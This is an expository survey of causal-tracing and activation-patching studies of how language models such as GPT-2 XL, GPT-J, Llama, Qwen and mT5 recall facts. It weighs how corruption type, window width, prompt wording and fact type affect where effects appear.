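Suppose that "Paris" and its competitor are the only possible answers. Raising the logit difference from −5 to −3 increases the probability of "Paris" from about 0.7% to 4.7%, a gain of 4 points. Raising it from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 points. Both changes add 2 to the logit difference, but the probability rises far more when the change brings "Paris" past its competitor. Measured by probability, a token that nearly restores the answer can therefore look much more than twice as important as one that contributes half as much.

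Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject in two ways. For each, they restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at each token, five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| How the subject is corrupted | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with another name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
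| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the middle subject tokens had a larger total effect than the last subject token. This shows that the last subject token's lead over the rest of the name depends considerably on how one measures recovery. It doesn't refute the early site, because the total includes the first few layers, where the model is still assembling the name. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that lower the score of the right answer. If the corrupted run already gives the answer a probability near zero, such a component can hardly lower it further.

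### Noise or a different name

The corrupted run also determines what a trace can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that a trace follows only information that differs between the clean and corrupted runs. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" tests which components handle the landmark. Changing the language to Italian would test where the model represents the language, and changing "city of" to "country of" would test how it selects an attribute. If those words came after the subject, this last change would have exactly zero effect at every subject token, as happened when Liu and colleagues added noise to the relation.

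Random noise damages all the information in the subject's name, so the model may no longer represent the subject as a landmark, a tower or a thing with a location. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" preserves most of this information and mainly changes which building is named.

Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption on 145 pairs of factual prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. They restored five MLP outputs at a time at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak with a substituted name, whichever measure of recovery they used. Across different window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a substituted name.

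This is a serious challenge to the early site. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, because the noisy vectors are unlike the vectors it was trained on. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences about two people and a gift. Certain attention heads normally put a weight of 0.58 on the name they should copy. After noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers instead swapped one name for the other, the heads kept their usual pattern and attended to the swapped name.

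The higher peak with noise doesn't have to be an artefact, though. If the middle MLPs at "Tower" supply both "this is a landmark in a European city" and "this is in Paris", restoring them after noise brings back both. After a swap with the Colosseum, the corrupted run already contains the first, so the MLPs have less to restore, and the smaller effect would be closer to the fact itself. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. They also found that noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, substituting numbers produced sharper peaks than noise did.

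The strength and shape of the noise matter as well. Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the token embeddings, a third of their usual amount, reduced the answer's probability too little for a useful trace. Uniform noise gave smaller effects than their standard choice but was still usable, as was noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that slightly less noise than the original amount can let the model recover the right answer.

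*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the subject's embeddings with a constant vector instead of noise. The vector is trained so that restoring the component under study brings back as much of the right answer as possible. The goal is to remove information about the subject without sending the model misleading signals. On test prompts for GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the trained constant.

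Most MLP and attention outputs had small positive effects with noise, but with the constant a few had large effects and the rest had almost none. At the final token, restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. Meng and colleagues' best attention window recovered about the same share (8.0 of 18.6 points), but it covered ten layers, from 28 to 37. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts differed and the constant was trained to favour recovery. The layers still match closely, so the attention result at the final token seems to hold up well under a different kind of corruption. There is weaker evidence that the sharp MLP peak at the last subject token does too.

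### The width of the window

Restoring several layers together also changes the height and position of a peak. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs at the last subject token one layer at a time and found only a weak peak at layer 15. They then compared restoring neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as adding up the separate effects, for windows of three, five and ten layers respectively.

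The larger effect from restoring a window of layers could be real. Several MLPs may have to act together before the right answer overtakes its competitors, in which case restoring any one of them would have little effect. A wide window also removes noise from neighboring layers. If only layer 15 is restored, the MLPs at layers 16 and 17 still add noisy outputs to the same state, and restoring all three removes that interference. Under both explanations, the effect should be attributed to the window as a whole.

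Hase and colleagues also found that effects in GPT-J increase with the width of the window. They noticed that this distorts results near the first and last layers, where part of the window would fall outside the network. With a width of ten, and layers numbered from 1, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layers 1 to 4 that comes only from restoring more MLPs, and for many facts the effect peaked at layer 5. As they narrowed the window, these peaks moved towards layer 1, and similar peaks near the end moved from layer 24 towards layer 28.

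Clipping doesn't explain the main results for GPT-2 XL, because in Meng and colleagues' traces every window centred on layers 4 to 42 has its full ten layers, including the windows centred on layers 17 and 32. In shallower networks, or for facts that peak very early or very late, clipping can shift the reported peak by several layers.

The first layers also complicate the search for a peak. Zhang and Nanda found large MLP effects in the first three layers at the last subject token but set them aside. The first MLP of GPT-2 strongly influences the output on every task, so its effect reveals little about facts. Excluding the first layers is sensible, but it means that "the peak" often refers to the highest point in the middle layers rather than across all layers.

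### Different wordings of one fact

All the choices so far belong to the researcher's method, but the reported layer also changes when the method stays the same and only the sentence changes. *KnowledgeDebugger*, which presents a tool for tracing and editing single facts, gives these examples for GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Reported layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
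| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |

The tool's developers point out that the layers vary but mostly fall in the same part of the network. If each one represents a window of ten layers, like those of Meng and colleagues, the windows for layers 12 and 16 share six layers, as do those for 16 and 20, while those for 12 and 20 share only two. The prompts are few and hand-picked, and the developers say the variation needs closer study.

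The model relies on more than the name in these prompts. In the two Space Needle prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-ranked tokens by layer 2 or 3. It didn't appear that early when "downtown" came at the beginning of the sentence. The developers think the model matches "downtown" with "Seattle" early on, which would raise the rank of "Seattle" at the final token for reasons that have little to do with recalling where the building is.

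The Eiffel Tower prompts with reported layers of 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask makes the model's computation identical through the last subject token in the two clean runs. If the MLPs retrieve "Paris" at that token, they do so at the same layers and with the same weights in both prompts.

So the four-layer difference can't come from the model retrieving the fact at a different layer of the subject's tokens. The tokens after the name may draw on the subject's state at different layers, or the particular noise samples may have favoured different layers. The tool might also have taken the peak from another token in one of the prompts. Comparing the full curves for "Tower" under both wordings, with the same noise, would help separate these explanations.

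## For which facts and prompts does the pattern hold?

A language model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it memorized where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. Meng and colleagues count a fact as known whenever the model answers correctly, so their test includes both cases. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues sorted completions by how the model probably arrived at them and traced each kind separately. In GPT-2 XL, only the completions that probably came from memory showed a clear MLP peak at the last subject token. The pattern also changes when the prompt already contains the answer, or when the model has to give several answers or combine two facts.

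### Recalled facts, heuristics and guesses

Saynova and colleagues used four groups of completions:

| Kind | How they chose the completions | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct, stable answers about fairly well-known subjects, with no sign of a heuristic | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" (Singapore) |
| Heuristics | Stable answers about invented subjects, with one detectable cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" (Japan) |
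| Guesswork | Answers about little-known subjects that appear under only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" (Russia, though Berlin is correct) |
| Generic text | Next words in Wikipedia sentences that don't call for a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" (book) |

An answer counted as stable if the model ranked it in the top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. To detect heuristics, the researchers checked whether the answer overlapped with the spelling of the name and whether the model linked the name alone to that city or country. They also checked whether the model gave the same answer when "He", "She" or "It" replaced the subject.

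They traced 1,000 completions of each kind and divided each indirect effect by that prompt's total effect. This gives every prompt the same weight, unlike the averages of Meng and colleagues.

For exact recall, the effect of the MLPs peaked clearly in the middle layers at the last subject token. For guesses and generic text, the late MLPs at the final token were decisive and had a much larger effect than they did for exact recall. No single position stood out for heuristics, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text.

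Attention knockout gave similar results. When the researchers blocked attention from the final token to the subject in nine adjacent layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. Blocking attention to the other words instead lowered it by about 50% for guesses and generic text, and by much less for exact recall. The final token therefore seems to rely mostly on the subject when the model recalls a fact, and more on the rest of the sentence when it guesses.

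For heuristics, hiding the subject made almost no difference. This makes sense when the wording alone suggests the answer, and for such prompts the answer's probability even rose. The result is harder to explain for "Hirashima Hideyoshi". The name is the only clue to Japan, yet hiding such names lowered the probability only slightly. Perhaps this clue can reach the final token in many layers, so blocking nine of the 48 isn't enough.

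The researchers then traced a mixture of 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristics and 330 guesses. On average, the MLPs at the last subject token were again decisive, although two thirds of the prompts came from groups that didn't show this pattern on their own. If, for example, restoring these MLPs recovered 30% of the lost probability for recalled facts and nothing for the other prompts, the average would be about 10%, with a peak in the same place. A reader couldn't tell from the curve that most of the prompts had contributed nothing. When the researchers averaged raw probabilities, the recalled facts dominated even more, perhaps because the model assigned higher probabilities to their answers.

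The prompts in earlier tracing work may well have been such a mixture. Among the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that might rely on heuristics and about 478 that probably involve exact recall. Most of the others concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact. Some prompts give the answer away, such as one ending in "professionally plays the sport of ice". For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the right answer more likely.

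These counts are rough because the filters show only that a heuristic was available, and the model may have memorized a fact that it could also have guessed. The exact-recall group's 1,322 prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts from seven relations, so many of the 1,000 traces concern the same fact in different words. The main results come from the completions with the highest probabilities, and low-probability completions showed larger effects at the final token. Some of the difference between recalled facts and guesses may therefore reflect differences in the model's confidence.

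The groups also overlap more than their averages suggest, so the trace of a single prompt can indicate how a model reached its answer, but not reliably. A small neural network given single-prompt traces identified the right group about 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It misclassified 52 of 250 exact recalls as heuristics.

### Memorized phrases

The model also needs memory to complete "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia", but it doesn't have to look up a property of a subject. An informal experiment with about 40 prompts compared such phrases with facts in GPT-2 XL. Each prompt had noise on a single token, and the traces restored hidden states. The strongest effects moved from the noised token to the final token at different depths:

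| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers around which the effect moved |
|---|---|---|
| Strings that aren't English | ".co.uk" | 7–13 |
| Common English phrases | "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" | 15–22 |
| Facts | "The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff" | 25–35 |

The range for facts includes layer 32, where Meng and colleagues found that attention at the final token had its largest effect. Completing a stock phrase may require little more at the final token than the identity of the earlier word, which is available in early layers, whereas recalling a fact would require information about the subject that the MLPs add later.

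In every case the effects had to begin at the noised token and end at the final one, so only the depth at which they shifted between the two is informative. The traces restored whole hidden states, so they can't show whether the MLPs contribute less to a memorized phrase than to a fact. The noise was also nearly four times as strong as in the original study.

The factual prompts also usually had more words after the noised token, and GPT-2 XL was less confident in their answers. Varying the number of words in a few prompts had little effect on the layer. The effect of confidence is harder to separate from that of memorization, because the model tends to be confident about phrases it has memorized.

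### Answers that the prompt contains

If a passage in the prompt gives the answer, the model can copy it. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* examines this in ATLAS, a model that answers questions using retrieved text. When asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS answers "Milan" if the passage calls Milan the official capital of Sweden, but "Stockholm" if the passage calls Milan the capital of Italy.

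In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer in the passage with a false one and measured

Y = log [p(false answer) / p(right answer)]

They then inserted states from the run with the false answer into the run with the right answer, to see which states moved Y towards the false answer. States at the object's tokens in the passage had by far the largest effects, while those at the subject and relation tokens had almost none.

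This follows partly from the design, since the researchers changed only the object's tokens. The effect could still have moved to other tokens in later layers, as it does in GPT-2 XL, but it mostly stayed at the object's tokens. ATLAS has a separate decoder that can read the object's state directly, which probably explains why the information doesn't have to move to the end of the prompt.

In the second experiment, the passage contained the false answer, and the researchers added noise to the passage's subject or relation. Both kinds of noise reduced the model's likelihood of copying the false answer by similar amounts, and the states at these tokens mattered mainly in early layers. The model seems to use the subject and relation to determine whether the passage is relevant, and then to copy the answer from the object's tokens.

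Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, compared copying with recall in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They wrote paragraphs that contradicted facts the models had learned, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then asked about those facts. They separated the responses that followed the paragraph from those that didn't. In the corrupted run, they replaced the subject with special tokens that carry no text, and in the restored run, they restored one token's outputs in all layers at once.

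The MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect when the models' answers didn't follow the paragraph, but no single position or component did when the answers followed it. A classifier given only these effects distinguished the two kinds of response with 92.8% accuracy in GPT-2 XL, and the effect of the MLPs at the last subject token was its most useful input. This is good evidence that the early site is tied to recall from memory and isn't a feature of every sentence that names a subject.

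Monea and colleagues conclude that answering from a paragraph in the prompt is a more distributed process than recall. That may be true, but their trace damages the subject and doesn't test the word "Rome" in the paragraph separately from other tokens, so it could easily miss the model copying its answer from that word. The trace also restores all layers together, so it doesn't show which layers matter.

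Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between copying and recall by changing the states at one position. They averaged the hidden states for passages that were irrelevant to the question and for passages that gave a false answer to it, and took the difference:

v = average state (irrelevant passage) − average state (relevant passage)

Adding a multiple of v should push the model towards recall, and subtracting one should push it towards copying. The researchers tried this at the subject, at the false object in the passage and at the final token.

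Subtracting 3v at the subject, the false object or the final token induced copying. Restoring recall required adding 30v, and this worked only at the false object. Changing the state of the subject or the final token reduced copying but didn't bring back the right answer. With the change at the false object, the share of right answers on one set of questions rose from near zero to 66% in Gemma 2 2B, but only to 25% in the smaller OLMo 2 1B. In Gemma, attention to the false object fell and attention to the subject increased.

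The object in the passage therefore has a special role in copying, but the experiment may not have found a switch between copying and recall. A change of 30v is large enough to make the model's text noticeably less fluent, so it may have made the false answer unreadable to the model. The instructions also told the model to copy an answer if the passage contained one and to use its own knowledge otherwise, so a model that could no longer read the false answer would return to recall anyway.

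Farahani and colleagues suggest that the final token is too late because the model already relies on the passage by then. But they also changed this token's state in early layers, before it would normally contain much information from the passage, so another explanation may be needed.

### Questions with several answers

A model that lists cities in China has to recall several objects for one subject without repeating any. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied such lists in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They prompted the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analyzed the cases in which all three answers were correct.

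Suppose the model has written "Beijing" and is about to write "Shanghai". The researchers traced this step twice, once with noise on the subject, "China", and once with noise on the first answer, "Beijing". In both traces, the largest effects on the next answer's probability were around 55 percentage points or more. With noise on the subject, the results resembled those for single facts. Early MLPs mattered at the subject and middle-layer attention mattered at the final token, although late MLPs at the final token also had large effects. With noise on the first answer, early MLPs mattered at that answer's tokens instead.

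An earlier answer can thus be as influential as the subject, but this doesn't mean the model retrieves "Shanghai" from "Beijing". If noise makes "Beijing" unrecognizable, the model may write "Beijing" again, which lowers the probability of "Shanghai". Restoring the first answer would then help mainly by preventing this repetition.

Yan and Jia separated these roles by converting the outputs of attention and the MLPs at the final token into scores for each answer. Attention in the middle layers mostly brought in the subject's name. The MLPs then raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores, and the MLPs strengthened this effect.

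The researchers also blocked attention from the final token to the earlier answers. As expected, the MLPs did less to suppress those answers, but they also did less to promote new ones. So earlier answers seem to help with recall, though less than the subject does. Perhaps "Beijing" makes other large Chinese cities more likely, or the state at that token still contains candidates from the previous step.

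This account gives the MLPs at the final token a larger role than the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues does. However, Yan and Jia acknowledge that the scores can't show whether those MLPs retrieve the cities or amplify weak signals that attention has brought from the subject. Attention promoted the answers more clearly for cities than for songs or films. The sample is also selective, because Llama gave three correct songs for only 261 of 2,077 artists. Each model was tested with only one wording per topic.

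### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for both names in the hidden states of six models. They left out questions that a model could answer without the word "Imagine" or without the first relation, "performer". They read the states with Patchscopes, the method that Hochman and colleagues applied to names.

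For questions the models answered correctly, the table shows how often each name was readable and the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model (number of layers) | Intermediate entity at the last subject token | Final answer at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
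| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The models thus seem to take the first step at "Imagine" and the second at the final token. The exact layers are less certain because Patchscopes lets the model process the inserted state further, which could turn a state that means only "the performer of Imagine" into "John Lennon".

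In all six models, an MLP at the final token ranked the predicted token first more often than an attention sublayer did. For single facts in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found the opposite. This suggests that more of the recall happens at the final token in two-step questions than in single-fact prompts, though the two studies used different models.

Models often fail such questions even when they know both facts. Biran and colleagues suspect the first step sometimes finishes too late. The middle layers would then pass Lennon's name to the final token with only the upper layers left to run, and those layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. In four of the six models, the intermediate entity did appear in a later layer, on average, when the model failed the question.

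One experiment tested this idea by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token, which gives the model another chance to process it. Depending on the model and the token, this fixed between 32% and 66% of the failed questions. But a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. The result shows that more processing in earlier layers can help, but not how often the model failed because its upper layers lacked the fact.

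In these prompts, the model can find Lennon at "Imagine" only because "performer" comes first. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examined the opposite order in Llama 2 7B, with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. The causal mask makes the state at "Mozart" the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father". In single-step prompts, the researchers confirmed that this state doesn't favour the correct parent over the other. That preference appears in later layers, at the relation and at the final token.

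The first step therefore does not always happen at the last subject token. In both word orders, the model seems to find the intermediate entity once it has processed both the subject and the first relation, which is at "Imagine" in one prompt and "mother" in the other.

The second order also often leads the model to answer with the intermediate entity, which is Mozart's mother Maria in this example. Yu and colleagues tested 568 questions in which all three entities were people. The model answered 52.3% correctly, gave the intermediate entity for 42.4%, and named the subject's own spouse for the remaining 5.3%.

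When the model answered with the intermediate entity, the upper layers at the first relation had a stronger influence on its answer. The state at "mother" must be the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where the model should answer "Maria", so in the upper layers it already gives that name a high score. If the final token receives this state at about layer 28, only the last few layers can still retrieve the name of Maria's husband, Leopold. These layers raise the score for "Leopold", but the state's direct contribution to "Maria" is larger.

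The researchers then changed the models so that lower layers could attend to states from higher layers. Accuracy improved in four models on five sets of reasoning questions. The improvement fits their explanation, although the extra computation might have helped for other reasons.

### Rules

A rule can also serve as the subject of a prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule appeared as a formula, a description and an instance, meaning a calculation with particular numbers. In all four models they tested, the largest effects were at the last subject token, which in the examples below is the end of "geometric mean". The layers with the largest effects depended on the form:

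| Form | Example | GPT-J | Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | "The formula for the geometric mean of a and b is" | 2–4 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Description | "The geometric mean can be described as" | 2–4 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Instance | "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is" | 13–15 | 12–14 | 15–16 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models store different forms of a rule in different layers, but the example prompts don't support this well. The description and the instance both begin with "The geometric mean", so the MLPs at the last subject token produce identical outputs in both clean runs, as they do for the two prompts that begin with "The Eiffel Tower".

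The peaks may differ because later tokens attend to the rule's name in higher layers when the model has to calculate with the rule. The calculation can't take place at the last subject token, because the numbers come later in the prompt. It's unclear which component the peaks are for, since Wang and colleagues present the traces as a study of MLPs but define the effect by restoring hidden states.

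The 1,000 prompts for each form are five copies of the same 200, so the samples are smaller than they look. The researchers also seem to have kept all 200 rules, whether or not a model could state them correctly. Under one wording, for example, GPT-J gave the geometric mean of two numbers as their product, without the square root. The averages may therefore combine recalled knowledge with guesses, as with CounterFact, and nobody has yet traced the two separately for rules.

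## Does the pattern hold in other models?

In most models traced since GPT-2 XL, the last subject token and the final token again have strong effects. The layers and components vary more between models than the positions do. The early site is often in lower layers than in GPT-2 XL, attention sometimes has a large effect there too, and researchers found no early site in a few models.

| Model | Position of the early site | Layers of the early site | Components at the early site | Components at the late site |
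|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Last subject token | Lower than in GPT-2 XL, about 3–8 of 28 | MLPs, also attention in the first layers | Attention |
| Llama 3 | Last subject token | Early | MLPs | Attention |
| Qwen2.5 | Last subject token | Early | MLPs and attention (studies disagree on which matters more) | Attention |
| EuroLLM (multilingual) | Last subject token | Early | MLPs | Attention and MLPs |
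| XGLM (multilingual) | No early site | – | – | Attention and MLPs |
| mT5 (multilingual) | Last subject token, with the first nearly as strong | All encoder layers | MLPs | Attention and MLPs |
| LLaDA and Dream (masked diffusion) | Last subject token, with weaker effects | Early to middle | MLPs, also attention in Dream | Attention |
| LLaVA models, entity shown in an image | No early site | – | – | Attention and MLPs |
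| Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, entity shown in an image | Image tokens, taken together | Early | MLPs and attention | Attention and MLPs |
| Mamba | Last subject token | Early to middle | None that acts only there | Output and state-space step |

Two regions in a map of hidden states are weak evidence that models share a mechanism, because the design of a trace makes those regions almost inevitable. The results for components are more informative. The largest model traced in these studies has 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest current models.

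### GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for editing thousands of facts at once. To choose which layers to edit, they traced GPT-J on 501 facts it predicts correctly, using the same noise and ten-layer windows as the GPT-2 XL study. MLPs at the last subject token and attention at the final token were again important. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs in the first layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect.

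This could mean that the attention heads in those layers store facts, for example by linking part of a name directly to an attribute. It could also mean that they assemble the name, copying "Space" and "Need" into the state at "le" so that the MLPs can recognize the building. Restoring the heads' clean outputs would help in either case, because later layers would receive either the fact or a name from which to recall it.

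To separate these possibilities, the researchers repeated the severing test from the original study, freezing either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at the last subject token. Freezing attention didn't shift the curve of effects across layers. Freezing the MLPs greatly reduced the effects in the lower layers, and this reduction shrank after layer 8. They concluded that early attention probably serves to recognize the subject's name and isn't important for recalling facts about it.

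The test supports this conclusion less directly than it may seem, because only "le" receives a clean state. The states at "The", "Space" and "Need" remain noisy, so attention at "le" can't collect clean information from them, whether or not the researchers freeze that attention. The test therefore couldn't have detected attention assembling the name, or a head that reads "Space" or "Need" and adds a fact. It is evidence against heads that look up facts from the state at "le" once that state contains the name. The Google DeepMind study of athletes provides better evidence for assembly, since it found that heads in the first two layers of Pythia 2.8B copied the earlier tokens of a name into its last token.

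The MLPs' contribution fades at a similar relative depth in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, though at different layer numbers. In GPT-J, it fades after layer 8 of 28, about 30% of the way through the network. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues put the corresponding change at around layer 18 of 48, or nearly 40%. The GPT-J map is coarser than the one for GPT-2 XL, because a window of ten layers covers more than a third of the network. If the window is clipped at the edge as in the original study, the result for layer 0 comes from restoring about the first five layers together, so the strong attention effect "in the first layers" may come from any of them.

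The MEMIT study edited layers 6 to 10 of GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, but reports no causal trace for it. Those layers are consistent with an early site in the lower part of the network, but they don't show whether early attention is as important as in GPT-J.

### Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. They grouped the models into four families, GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but the DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on text from its R1 model. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

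When the researchers restored clean outputs at the last subject token, early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention had notably large effects. The researchers measured how concentrated the effects were across layers using the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all layers contribute equally and approaches one when a single layer contributes everything. In the two Qwen-based models, the effect of attention was highly concentrated in the fourth layer.

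The severing test gave a different result. The researchers froze the layers in which the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Loss after severing attention | Loss after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

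By this measure, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that the test fails to suppress attention properly, because information can bypass a blocked layer. They therefore also zeroed the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers at the last subject token. They then measured a looser version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, which also counts words close in meaning to the candidate attributes. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, this rate fell sharply when early MLP outputs were zeroed. In the two Qwen-based models, it also fell sharply when early attention outputs were zeroed.

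Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual knowledge in early attention layers. But removing early attention also prevents the last subject token from receiving information from the rest of the name, so the related words would disappear even if the MLPs held every fact. Noise in the other tokens of the name would also explain the small losses from severing attention. All three results are consistent with early attention identifying the subject and the MLPs supplying most of the facts, as in GPT-J.

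One of their follow-up experiments suggests that name assembly is not the full explanation. With single-token subjects, which need no assembly, early attention still had larger effects in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. But an attention head could have this effect without storing facts about the subject. It can attend to the token at its own position, so its clean output may contain a transformed copy of the subject's embedding, which would help the MLPs recognize the subject. In all the models in this experiment, the token just after the subject also became more important.

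The difference between families is less clear in the full set of models. Both attention and MLPs had early effects in Qwen. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong early attention effect, and Llama 3.2 3B lost many related words when its early attention outputs were removed. The DeepSeek model based on Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results in that test. To explain these differences, Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently separated the models with strong early attention effects from the others.

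A later study, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on a different set of facts. It reports that MLPs were the main component at the early site, with a secondary contribution from early attention. Together, the two studies are good evidence that early attention has an unusually large effect in Qwen, but not that it replaces the MLPs as the main store of facts.

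Choe and colleagues don't examine the final token in detail. Their restoration maps include all tokens, but they discuss the results only for the subject and the token after it. They ran the severing and zeroing tests only at the last subject token. The evidence for a late site in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B comes from the masked diffusion study, which used these two models for comparison and found that upper-layer attention at the final token had strong effects.

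### Multilingual models and other word orders

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traces fact recall in two GPT-style multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM, and in the encoder–decoder model mT5. In mT5, an encoder processes the whole prompt with attention in both directions, then a separate decoder writes the answer while attending to the encoder's output.

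The study covered English and ten other languages. English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Russian and Ukrainian usually put the verb between the grammatical subject and the object. Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Persian put it at the end, and Arabic and Hebrew put it first. The researchers had too few correct answers to analyze Japanese, Hebrew and Persian in the GPT-style models, or Korean in XGLM. Because the GPT-style models predict the next token, the researchers tested them only on sentences that ended with the answer. The evidence from EuroLLM on other word orders therefore comes from Turkish, Korean and Arabic sentences that happened to end that way. mT5 can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, so its results cover all eleven languages and more natural word orders.

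The researchers added noise to the subject as in the original study but measured recovery by the answer's logit, since they found that probability exaggerated the effects of some tokens. The three models differed more from each other than the languages did:

- EuroLLM had an early site in the MLPs at the last subject token.
- mT5 had one that extended through all 24 encoder layers, and the first subject token was almost as important as the last.
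- XGLM had no early site in either its MLPs or its attention, even in English.

The design of mT5 probably explains both of its differences from GPT-2 XL. Its encoder has no causal mask, so the first token of a name can draw on the rest of it. The decoder also reads the encoder's final states directly. Information at the subject therefore doesn't have to move to another token before the encoder ends, and restoring it can help in any encoder layer. The missing early site in XGLM is harder to explain, because XGLM has the same basic design as GPT-2 XL.

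In all three models, both attention and MLPs had strong effects at the late site, just before the last layers. Fierro and colleagues also looked for MLPs at the final token that ranked the answer first when no earlier attention sublayer had. In the two GPT-style models, MLPs extracted the answer this way for most languages, but attention dominated extraction in English, as it does in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, the decoder's attention to the encoder performed most of the extraction.

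Some of the late MLP effect might come from guesses based on the relation. Saynova and colleagues found that late MLPs at the final token matter more for guesses than for memorized facts. XGLM predicted the right object for 44% of the English facts but only 5% of the Ukrainian ones, so its correct answers in the weaker languages may include more guesses. Fierro and colleagues didn't separate guesses from memorized facts.

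They also tested what the final token's state contains by moving it between languages. For example, they could take this state from the English prompt "France's capital is" and insert it into a Spanish prompt meaning "The capital of Germany is". If the model then answers with the English name of Germany's capital, the inserted state must have specified the language but not yet the answer. EuroLLM responded this way for 525 of 827 pairs of English and Russian prompts.

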